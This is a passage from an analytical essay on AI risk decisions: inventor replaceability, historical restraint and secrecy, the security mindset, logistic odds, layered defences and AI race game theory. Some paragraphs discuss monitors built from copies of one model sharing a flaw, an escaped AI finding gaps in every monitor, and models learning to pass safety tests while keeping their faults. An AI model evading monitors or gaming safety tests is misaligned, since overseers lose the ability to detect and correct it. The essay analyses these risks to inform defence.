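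He thought deliberate acceleration was more serious. In 2023 he judged that OpenAI had probably made catastrophe more likely. He thought Anthropic's expected effect was good, because it sped AI up less and had a better claim to be safer than its rivals, but he was quite uneasy about its plan and would not have pursued it himself. Conjecture, which would put the burden of proof on such a plan, replied that it too was mainly worried about deliberate acceleration.

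### Whether somebody else would have built it

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list shows that inventors are often replaceable, but not how often, because they did not count the inventions that only one person made.

Researchers have measured this more directly for flaws in software. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may keep it secret and use it for spying, which is dangerous if criminals find it too. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a secret collection in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, reports a higher figure. Of more than 4,300 flaws in widely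 used software, such as web browsers and Android, 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

The two results differ partly because they come from different data. The RAND figure leaves out flaws that a second person found and kept secret, while Herr and colleagues studied software that many people were searching for flaws at once. Even at 20% a year, it would take about three years for somebody else to find half of the flaws, so a person who withheld one could expect it to stay unknown to others for some time. AI could shorten this time, since people who use the same model to search the same program will probably find many of the same flaws.

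Building a new kind of AI system takes much more work than finding a flaw, and more people compete to do it. Even so, Conjecture argued that AI developers are less replaceable than they think, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and they faced little commercial pressure. It also thought that if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to very large language models, the field might have continued with smaller, more specialized systems, some of which would have been safer.

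The history of GPT-3 gives this some support. Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to train the model on ten thousand of the best available chips when a few dozen was considered a lot. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that many of his colleagues were sceptical. Google had invented the underlying design, but its leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model and changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that no other company was ready to spend so much on the idea.

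The same history shows how quickly this changes. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked and that customers would pay for it, companies in the United States and China copied it. A participant who said in 2019 that somebody else would soon do the same was probably wrong by a few years, but in 2023 she would have been right. People who enter a field early therefore have more reason to doubt that they are replaceable than people who enter later.

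### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts points out that people pursue very few of the technologies they could, since many are useless. Nobody builds machines to spread caviar on roads, for example. If dangerous AI would almost certainly kill its makers, it is worth no more to them than such a machine, and economic pressure doesn't force them to build it.

The makers of a dangerous technology may disagree about the danger, or may expect to profit before the harm arrives. AI Impacts answers that people have also held back from technologies with obvious value because of concerns about safety or ethics. For example, scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell in 1997, but many countries have since banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that they have done it. Minor obstacles can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that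 a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around that time.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a profitable technology always arrives as soon as it can. They are weaker evidence that the world could stop AI, because penicillin arrived in the end and governments give up very little by banning human cloning. Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but then secretly expanded its own programme.

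Scientists have recently tried to stop a hazard well before anyone can create it. The molecules of living things have a consistent handedness. Proteins, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made from molecules of the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. They recommended that nobody do or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had previously worked towards creating mirror life.

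Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limits should be. They found it easier to oppose creating a complete mirror bacterium than to agree about the steps leading to it, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell structure that makes proteins. Some of these steps could help develop drugs that last longer in the body.

Restraint is easier with mirror bacteria than with AI. The 38 scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, and no large company depended on the result. Chemists can also make many useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. The scientists' warning suggests that people can give up a dangerous goal if they act before it becomes valuable. It is little evidence that they can do so afterwards, and they have not yet faced much temptation to continue.

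### Secrecy and the atomic bomb

Early in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized that the process might make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish experiments on whether a splitting atom releases the neutrons needed to split others. The New York group was willing to wait, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results in March and April, and the New York group then published its own. Within weeks of the April paper, several German physicists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium.

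Szilard had more success in 1940, when American scientists set up a committee to review papers on the subject before publication. At his urging, Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and so might work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and got a worse result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, since cost and supply also influenced the choice. Still, the project might have gone differently if German scientists had read Fermi's results.

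Secrecy also helped reveal the American bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

In 1939 withholding research had almost no effect because one capable group did not take part. A year later it probably delayed a rival somewhat, because most of the leading researchers outside Germany were cooperating. The participants in 1939 could not have known whether withholding would work, and each had reason to doubt that it would unless the others agreed.

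Many of these scientists went on to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 for this reason. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he left. Histories usually describe him as the only scientist to resign from the project on moral grounds before its first test in July 1945. There is no sign that his departure delayed the test.

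Rotblat was replaceable, as the engineer expects to be. But he had joined because he believed that a German bomb was likely, and that belief was out of date when he arrived. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had reduced its support. The Allies kept racing for more than two years against a rival that had mostly dropped out, because they could not see what it was doing. AI companies similarly struggle to judge one another's unreleased systems. Nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after their original reason for joining had gone. His example suggests that anyone who joins a project because of a rival should decide beforehand what news about the rival would make her leave.

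### How much time a withheld model buys

An AI company can withhold a finished model instead of refusing to build it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released the original in November. Withholding it had delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months, although GPT-2 turned out not to be dangerous enough for the delay to matter much.

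The time available today depends partly on open models, which anyone can download and no company can withdraw. In October 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that leading Chinese models, nearly all of which are open, had trailed the leading American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. These averages come from general tests, so the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

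If each month of preparation is worth 0.2 points, a gap of three to seven months is worth 0.6 to 1.4 points. These figures are an upper limit for a company acting alone, because another company may release a similar closed model sooner. However, keeping a model private might make the gap somewhat longer than estimated, because developers of open models sometimes learn from the answers of closed models that have been released.

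How people use a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to major technology companies and organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

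Limited release is most useful when the dangerous ability is about to spread anyway. If attackers will soon use similar models to find the same flaws, withholding the model to keep them secret offers little protection, but repairing the flaws prevents attacks that would otherwise have happened. Each repair achieves less if attackers would rarely have found the flaws.

Early access works only if the people who have it can finish the repairs in time. A company may fix its software in days, but hospitals and factories often run old versions for years, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong. Small groups of volunteers maintain some widely used programs and may receive more reports than they can handle. Biological weapons are a harder problem because nobody can fix a weakness in the human body the way a company fixes its software. Developing a vaccine and giving it to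 billions of people would probably take longer than the few months the company had gained.

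## What the security mindset says about doing nothing and doing a little

The security mindset is the habit, common among computer security specialists, of looking for flaws before an attacker finds them. Both sides of the dispute about AI appeal to it. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that a half-secure AI project is close to hopeless, while the 2023 reply to Conjecture uses it to argue that holding back is less safe than it looks.

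### Looking for the way a system fails

In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) remembers opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained a card to fill in so that the manufacturer could post the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He uses the term "security mindset" for security specialists' habit of thinking about how to make a thing fail, whereas engineers normally think about how to make it work.

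Yudkowsky developed the idea in two fictional dialogues. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a specialist called Coral explains why an adversary changes the problem. In Coral's example, a program accepts one-kilobyte messages. Of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible messages, perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. Even if a billion random messages arrived every second, none of the bad ones would turn up before the end of the universe, but an adversary who studies the program may find one.

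Many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. Such a programmer worries that a thief will read the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But a thief who can read one hidden part of the disk can probably read another, so even seven hidden keys would add little. Coral would store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that a computer can easily calculate from the password but nobody can feasibly reverse. The programmer then has a reason to think that stealing the file won't let a thief log in, however the thief got it, whereas hiding the key blocks only one attack he thought of.

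The same habit can protect people from dangers they never thought of. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, describes companies that sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. They assumed that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, which included bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this without foreseeing it if they had not relied on an address they didn't control.

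Arbital's *AI safety mindset* contrasts a bridge engineer, who has to find one design that stands up, with a cryptographer, who has to find a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. The failure of all attacks so far does not prove that the next will fail. The article also warns that extra complexity can make a system weaker. The German Enigma machine had a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for more scrambling, but this meant the machine could never encrypt a letter as itself. When codebreakers guessed that a message contained a certain 20-letter phrase, they could rule out about 54% of the wrong positions for it, because at least one letter would have matched the ciphertext there.

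### From the mindset to refusal

The argument for refusing has five steps:

1. An attacker searches for flaws, so a flaw too rare to appear by accident can still cause a disaster.
2. One flaw can be enough, however strong the rest of the system is.
3. A quiet history proves little. *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, a set of notes on Schneier's book *Beyond Fear*, observes that a house nobody has tried to burgle looks the same as one that has defeated many burglars.
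4. Builders can't simply add security to a finished product, because every part an attacker can reach has to be sound, along with everything those parts affect.
5. If a failure would be catastrophic, builders who have no good reason to think that attacks will fail should not deploy the system.

The security mindset might apply to AI even without an outside attacker. If its makers get its goals slightly wrong, a very capable system may look for ways around their restrictions, as an attacker would.

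Yudkowsky's other dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), applies the argument to an imaginary start-up. Its head, Mr Topaz, has $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries, and he plans to think about security once he has a prototype. An investor asks Coral to give Topaz some tips. Coral expects this to achieve nothing, because secure drones would take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and Topaz is worried about competitors. An adviser would lose every argument with him, so the company needs a co-founder with the security mindset. Funding a safer rival might not help either. Investors can't tell a real specialist from someone who just talks confidently about security, and Topaz might hurry if he had a competitor.

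By this reasoning, the engineer's authority matters as much as her skill, because if she cannot delay a release, she is in the same position as Topaz's adviser.

Coral may be too pessimistic about what a company can learn. A commenter on the dialogue described a medical equipment maker that put one of its developers in charge of security and sent him to hacker conferences for some years, after which he could judge consultants and hire good staff. The commenter also knew of another large company where the security staff grew tired of having no influence and left.

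Another commenter, who had worked in fraud prevention, questioned whether one flaw is enough. Thieves already have many people's card numbers, and banks accept a steady loss because stopping all fraud would cost more. A reader answered that small holes may unexpectedly grow. But a bank can refund its customers and tighten its rules after a bad year. Coral allows for this too, asking whether Topaz could repay everyone if thieves emptied every drone in a single day. The strict argument is meant for systems whose owners could not recover from a failure.

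The fifth step also doesn't settle the engineer's decision, because it applies to whoever decides on deployment. If Topaz is going to launch anyway, it doesn't follow that nobody should repair the worst holes first. That conclusion also requires showing that the repairs would achieve almost nothing or would do harm.

### From the same mindset to taking part

Refusing to contribute is also a plan, and it can fail. According to *In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve*, "don't accelerate" feels like the conservative default, so people who normally look for weaknesses in plans forget to do so with this one. An engineer who did look might find that her refusal depends on her replacement being nearly as careful as she is, or on a government acting in time. A plan for every developer to hold back fails if just one goes ahead, as in the earlier example of ten groups deciding whether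 to publish.

People who design electric locks face a similar choice of default. When the power fails, a vault should stay locked, but a fire exit should unlock. The designer has to ask which failure would be worse, because asking which option involves doing less doesn't settle the choice.

Security specialists also expect some of their defences to fail. Even with the passwords hashed, Coral would still stop strangers from reading the password file, in case somebody has secretly learned to break the hash. Coral would also add random data, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, which makes it harder to crack many weak passwords at once. LinkedIn had not done this when thieves stole its hashes in 2012, and outsiders recovered most of the passwords. Large organizations increasingly design their networks on the assumption that an attacker is already inside, so that one stolen login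 does not give access to everything.

This is good evidence that experts value partial protection, but Coral wants the extra layers behind a main wall that ought to hold by itself. She expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break twenty home-made codes applied in sequence in an afternoon, even if the amateur who applied them thinks no enemy could. AI developers have no equivalent of the hash, since nobody has a comparably sound reason to think that a system much more capable than people would keep to the goals its developers intended. Without a main wall, the value of the layers depends on how they combine.

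### The logistic success curve

When the investor hopes to raise the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%, Coral replies that hard work does not add percentage points. It multiplies the odds. On this view a safety measure adds a certain amount of log-odds:

log-odds = ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure)

One extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. What this does to the chance of success depends on where the project starts.

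| Chance of success before | After one more unit of log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
| 15% | 32% | 17 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

The chance of success plotted against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks a few tactful tips might improve them to 200,000 to 1. His chance of success would then rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise another project's chance from 15% to about 47%.

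A gain at the bottom of the curve is small but may still matter. If eight billion lives depended on Topaz, an extra 0.0004 percentage points would be worth 32,000 expected lives. The curve is a reason to look for a project where the same effort would achieve more, but it doesn't show that the effort is wasted.

It also helps the engineer less than one might expect in deciding whether to join. She thinks her work would raise the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 70% to 71%, a gain of about 0.048 in log-odds. If the chance were really 1%, the same gain in log-odds would add only about 0.05 percentage points. But if her work also makes the hazard arrive sooner, the lost preparation lowers the log-odds, and the resulting harm in percentage points shrinks in the same proportion. Work that does more good than harm at 70% would still do so at 1%. At 1%, though, she has much more reason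 to look for something that could transform the situation, such as a ban.

Karnofsky wants to reduce risk at the margin. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he does not use a logistic success curve on which disaster is almost certain unless companies adopt far better safety measures than anyone is on track for. His disagreement with Yudkowsky seems to be mostly about how likely survival is to begin with. The curve is fairly straight between 20% and 80%, and the engineer's 0.048 units add roughly 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points to the chance of survival anywhere in that range. Somebody who thinks survival is more likely than not can therefore accept the curve and still favour small improvements.

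A more doubtful assumption is that a given measure adds the same log-odds in every project. If a system has two fatal flaws, repairing one may add nothing until somebody repairs the other.

### Doors and layers

A house has three doors. Two have strong locks that stop 90% of break-in attempts, and the third has a weak lock that stops 10%. A burglar who knows this tries the weak door and gets in 90% of the time. If the owner improves the strong locks until they stop 99% of attempts, his success rate doesn't change. If she improves the weak lock until it stops half of them, he gets in 50% of the time.

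The result depends on what the burglar knows. A burglar who picked a door at random would get in about 37% of the time, and better locks on the two good doors would reduce this to about 31%. Attackers also switch to another route when a defender closes one off. According to the notes on *Beyond Fear*, as bank vaults became harder to blow open, robbers began kidnapping the managers' families.

Now put the barriers one behind another, so that the burglar has to pass all three, and let each fail 20% of the time. If they fail independently, he gets through 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. This is the best case for incremental mitigation, since three mediocre barriers make a good one. The danger is a flaw that they share. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all three at once, then

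chance of total failure = 5% + (95% × 0.8%) ≈ 5.8%

That is about seven times as high. A fourth layer with the same flaw would reduce it only to about 5.2%, but halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to about 3.3%. An AI company that uses three copies of one model to watch a fourth may have much less protection than it thinks, because whatever gets past one copy will probably get past the others. The engineer might do more good by finding out which flaws the existing safeguards share than by building another safeguard.

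Weak barriers are much more useful when somebody is watching them, because watching limits how many times an attacker can try. An attacker with a 0.8% chance per attempt has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If defenders have a 20% chance of catching him after each failure, his chance of ever getting through is only about 3.9%.

### When the model recommends spending nothing

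Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), of the University of Maryland, worked out how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. The company chooses the amount that gives the largest net benefit:

net benefit = (chance of a breach before − chance after) × loss from a breach − amount spent

"The Economics of Information Security Investment" concludes that a company should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost too much. Under the formulas the paper studies, the best amount to spend on security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss from a breach.

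One of their formulas shows why doing nothing can be best. In an example where a breach would cost $1 million, each $100,000 of spending multiplies the chance of a breach by the original chance.

| Chance of a breach before | After spending $100,000 | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | $9,900 |
| 50% | 25% | $250,000 |
| 95% | 90.25% | $47,500 |

Only the company in the middle row recovers what it spends. Since further spending achieves less and less, a company should spend nothing if its original chance of a breach is below about 3% or above about 89%. In the other formula that Gordon and Loeb studied, however, the best amount to spend keeps rising as the information becomes more vulnerable.

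*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that the model assumes the first dollar does the most good. The opposite is true at the bottom of the logistic curve. Starting from a 1% chance of success, three successive one-unit increases in log-odds add 1.7, 4.3 and 9.9 percentage points. A first step that looks like a waste of money may therefore be worth taking at that end of the curve if somebody can pay for the rest.

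The model gives little support for neglecting a catastrophic risk, because a larger potential loss justifies spending even when a breach is more likely. If the loss in the example were $100 million instead of $1 million, the company should spend something unless a breach were more than about 99.9% likely. The model also leaves out how attackers react. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes this and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more, and that the best amount jumps at certain levels of vulnerability.

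Spending nothing on protection also differs from refusing, because the company in Gordon and Loeb's model still keeps the information and accepts the risk. A company that can't protect its customers' records at a reasonable price might do better to delete them. The equivalent for AI would be not to build the system.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded. The argument was serious, although the title and date were a joke. He thought humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI, and that doubling its chance of survival would move that chance "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people discouraged by this measure their work in log-odds. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival then earns one unit of what he called dignity, whatever the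 chance was to begin with. On this scale, even a warning that managers ignore may be worth something, because they might have listened.

Anything that raises the overall chance of survival also raises its log-odds, so switching to log-odds never changes which of two plans is better. It does change how the gains feel, which may help people keep working without deceiving themselves.

Much of the post warns against desperate measures, which are tempting because they offer a larger possible gain. For example, steady work might be sure to add 0.5 units of log-odds, while a gamble would add 5 units if it worked and nothing otherwise.

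| Chance of survival before | Gain from steady work | Gain from a gamble with a 10% chance of working | Chance of working that the gamble needs to match steady work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 points | 5.9 points | 1.1% |
| 50% | 12.2 points | 4.9 points | 25% |

Yudkowsky argues that people badly overestimate the chance that a desperate gamble will work, which weakens the theoretical case for gambling when survival seems very unlikely. He thinks the field has so many unpleasant surprises that a plan that appears to have a 40% chance of working has practically none. Desperate people also tend to assume that unwelcome claims are false because they would be doomed if the claims were true. Someone who does this with three independent claims, each 80% likely to be true, is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being the real one.

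He applies the same reasoning to lying and other unethical acts. He thinks they would not save the world and would destroy the trust that people would need if a real opportunity appeared. An engineer who faked a test result to frighten her employer into stopping should expect to be found out, and nobody would believe her next warning.

Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximize the log-odds of survival, but he found the framing depressing. He preferred to think about outs, the cards that could still win a player the game. This may be better for morale, though a player who concentrates on one winning card can easily forget how unlikely it is to come.

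Karnofsky describes a similar choice at Anthropic. When security goals seemed out of reach, staff could try "Hail Marys", which would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security step by step and hope that they would not have to meet the goals soon. MIRI, by contrast, shifted its focus from technical research to public communication and policy, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). That is an attempt to change the situation as a whole, and it breaks no ethical rule.

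### Imagined failures and real probabilities

Anyone with the security mindset can produce a long list of ways AI might go wrong, but the list doesn't show how likely they are. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) himself criticizes people who imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. He objects, much as Sunstein does, that this method can justify either side of a decision. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but a country without one might run short of power and collapse into anarchy.

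Imagination can distort an estimate in either direction. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), Schneier argues that inventing more terrorist plots makes people overestimate the risk of terrorism. But he also cites a paper by Magne Jørgensen whose title states that more risk analysis can increase over-optimism and over-confidence.

A defender of the security mindset can answer that it is meant for designing things, not for forecasting. Yudkowsky once discussed an AI system that might improve itself dangerously fast overnight, while nobody was watching. When the person he was talking to thought such speed unlikely, Yudkowsky answered that designers shouldn't have to guess, because they could make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for someone to approve the next step.

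This is a good answer when the precaution requires little sacrifice, as it does here. It works less well when people would have to abandon a project that might cure diseases, or turn down a job where they might reduce the risk. They then need to know how likely the failure is, and they can't learn that from the security mindset.

### Whether machine learning resembles computer security

The AI researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5%, doubts that intuitions from computer security apply to AI at all. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he points out that a rocket will explode if someone randomly doubles the size of its fuel tanks, whereas AI systems often improve when their developers make them larger. He also sees no adversary in the training process. Attackers adapt to security defences, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks will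 soon block almost none, but a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time does not become less reliable with use.

Pope accepts that users attack finished models, and that a badly trained AI could itself become an adversary. But he thinks developers should aim for training methods that don't create hostile systems. He also doesn't think an AI must resist every possible attack to have good values. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, and that doesn't make people evil. They try to avoid such situations, and an AI might do the same.

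His distinction between training and attack is useful, but it leaves some difficulties. A 1% chance of failure still adds up if many projects use the method, as it does over Häggström's repeated releases. Developers can also create something like an adversary by accident. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes their safety tests, it may learn to pass the tests while keeping its faults. They also have to choose a training method before they know whether it works 99% of the time or 50%.

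Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three were not neutral, since they were answering critics of their own work, who said it would destroy the world. But their complaint is fair when applied to the story of Topaz, because Yudkowsky made Topaz hopeless by design and invented the million-to-one odds. The story shows what to look for in a real company, such as whether its safety staff have any authority, but it isn't evidence of how many real companies are like Topaz's.

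### Which model fits which hazard

Three features of a hazard largely determine how much a small improvement is worth.

| Feature | If the hazard has it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something searches for gaps | Improvements help mainly at the weakest point | Improvements almost anywhere prevent some accidents |
| The protections share a flaw | Extra layers add little | Each extra layer greatly reduces the risk |
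| Defenders can recover from a failure and try again | They can learn from each failure, so modest protection may be enough | The protection has to work the first time |

An AI system that helps a hospital calculate doses may make mistakes, but it isn't trying to get them past the pharmacist who checks its work. The pharmacist's errors have different causes from the system's, and the hospital can correct its procedures after a mistake. Small improvements are therefore nearly always worthwhile in this setting.

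Filters against biological weapons are a harder case because users can try many phrasings, and filters trained on similar examples may all miss the same one. The filters do more good if the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account, since a determined user then gets only a few tries.

The physicists who worried in 1945 about igniting the atmosphere had no adversary, but they could not have repeated the test if they were wrong. Because an extra layer of protection would not have helped, they needed a sound reason to think ignition was impossible, which is what Coral asks for.

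An AI that permanently escaped human control would combine the worst answers in the table. It would search for gaps, it might find one flaw in every monitor, and people would have no second chance. Yudkowsky's pessimism is most convincing here. Even so, a monitor that caught such a system early, while its developers could still switch it off, would give them a second chance.

When the engineer estimated that she would lower the total risk by 1 point, she didn't know which part of the system she would work on. If the company asks her to strengthen its best safeguard while people are already getting around another one, the true figure may be close to zero. If she can work on the weakest safeguard, or build a monitor that fails for different reasons than the other safeguards, it may be well above 1 point. Before she accepts the job, she could ask what the company's testers broke most recently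 and whether she would have the authority to fix it.

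## Whether restraint by one party leads others to follow

An engineer can repair a weak safeguard without anyone else's cooperation, but the value of refusing the job, or of pausing a whole project, depends much more on how others respond. The hazard disappears if every company able to build a dangerous system refuses, but if only one refuses, another builds it, perhaps with less care. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to refuse because they expect different responses from others.

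### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives one company's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, and its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| The company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

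If racing alone is worth 4, the company and its rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. The company does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by holding back.

If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a hurried system might ruin its maker too, the company should do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are tempted to chase hares alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then

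value of holding back = 3p

value of racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

The two are equal when p is 50%, and above that the company should hold back.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a general version of this game. They find that a company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so, if both would gain more from cooperating, and if the result would be worse when neither does. It also has more reason to cooperate if it would lose less by cooperating alone or gain less by racing alone. A regulator could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by fining a lone racer 2 points. Askell and colleagues add that companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else.

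The 50% is only a forecast of the rival's choice. A public pause might also change that choice, because the rival sees the pause before deciding. Suppose racing alone is worth 4, and the rival has a 10% chance of holding back if the company races and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Holding back is then worth 3 × 50% = 1.5, and racing is worth (4 × 10%) + (1 × 90%) = 1.3. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever it raises the chance that the rival also holds back by more than 33 percentage points, even though the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if both chose at once.

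Cooperation is also easier when companies compete over many rounds. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. Neither gains by racing first as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one. Askell and colleagues think real competition in AI would unfold over many rounds, but they warn that very rapid progress could make it more like a single round, because a company that pulled far ahead would no longer need to fear retaliation.

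### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the sum

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about two countries racing to deploy AGI. In Tan's model, the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect when they deploy, because a catastrophe harms both countries equally, whichever of them causes it.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs 10. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000.

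payoff from deploying first = (80% × 100) − (20% × 1,000) − 10 = −130

payoff from coming second = −(20% × 1,000) = −200

Both countries expect a loss, but deploying first is better by 70. If the loss from the catastrophe is 10,000 instead, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, still a difference of 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In this example, these conditions hold when AGI is worth between 12.5 and 262.5. With the larger catastrophe, the upper limit rises to about 2,513.

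The arithmetic is correct, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and equally safely. It leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys yet. Suppose that outcome is worth 0, and q is the chance that the rival deploys at once if the country waits.

payoff from waiting = −200 × q

Waiting is now better than deploying if q is below 65%. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000, waiting is better if q is below 96.5%. Once the comparison includes this outcome, a worse catastrophe gives both countries more reason to wait, unless the rival is certain to deploy, in which case the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice.

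Even certainty that a rival will deploy AGI isn't enough to justify deploying first if the rival needs more time. Tan assumes that further safety research makes AGI safer. If the rival would deploy a year later with a 90% chance of safety, coming second would be worth −100, which is better than the −130 from deploying now.

Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each country should expect the other to accelerate. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which countries choose whether to race at all and stable cooperation is possible if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. He accepts that reliable monitoring could make waiting valuable again by showing a country that its rival can't deploy soon. But monitoring might also show that the rival is about to finish, and so provoke a last-minute dash.

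The model is therefore most convincing when applied to the end of a race between parties who are sure that neither will stop. It provides little evidence on whether restraint years earlier could prevent such a race. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they do not change the payoffs, but a pause could still help by making the rival less likely to deploy.

Tan's own remedies do change the payoffs. The winner could promise to share the prize, though in his example the other country would delay deployment until the combined benefits to both countries outweighed the risks only if it received about 49% of the prize. A regulator could instead require a deposit that a country would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice each country's loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the catastrophe were global ruin, but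 a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

A country that considers itself more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the rival's system would have only a 70% chance of being safe, coming second is worth −300, and waiting is better only if q is below about 43%. The same reasoning underlies the argument that a careful company should take part so that a careless one doesn't win. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all made this kind of argument. The three companies can't all be the most careful, but each may hurry because it believes it is.

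### Whether the rival is already racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that powerful countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with payoffs a supporter of racing might accept, then revise them in three steps. The right-hand column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how likely the rival's restraint must be for restraint to be the better choice.

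| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
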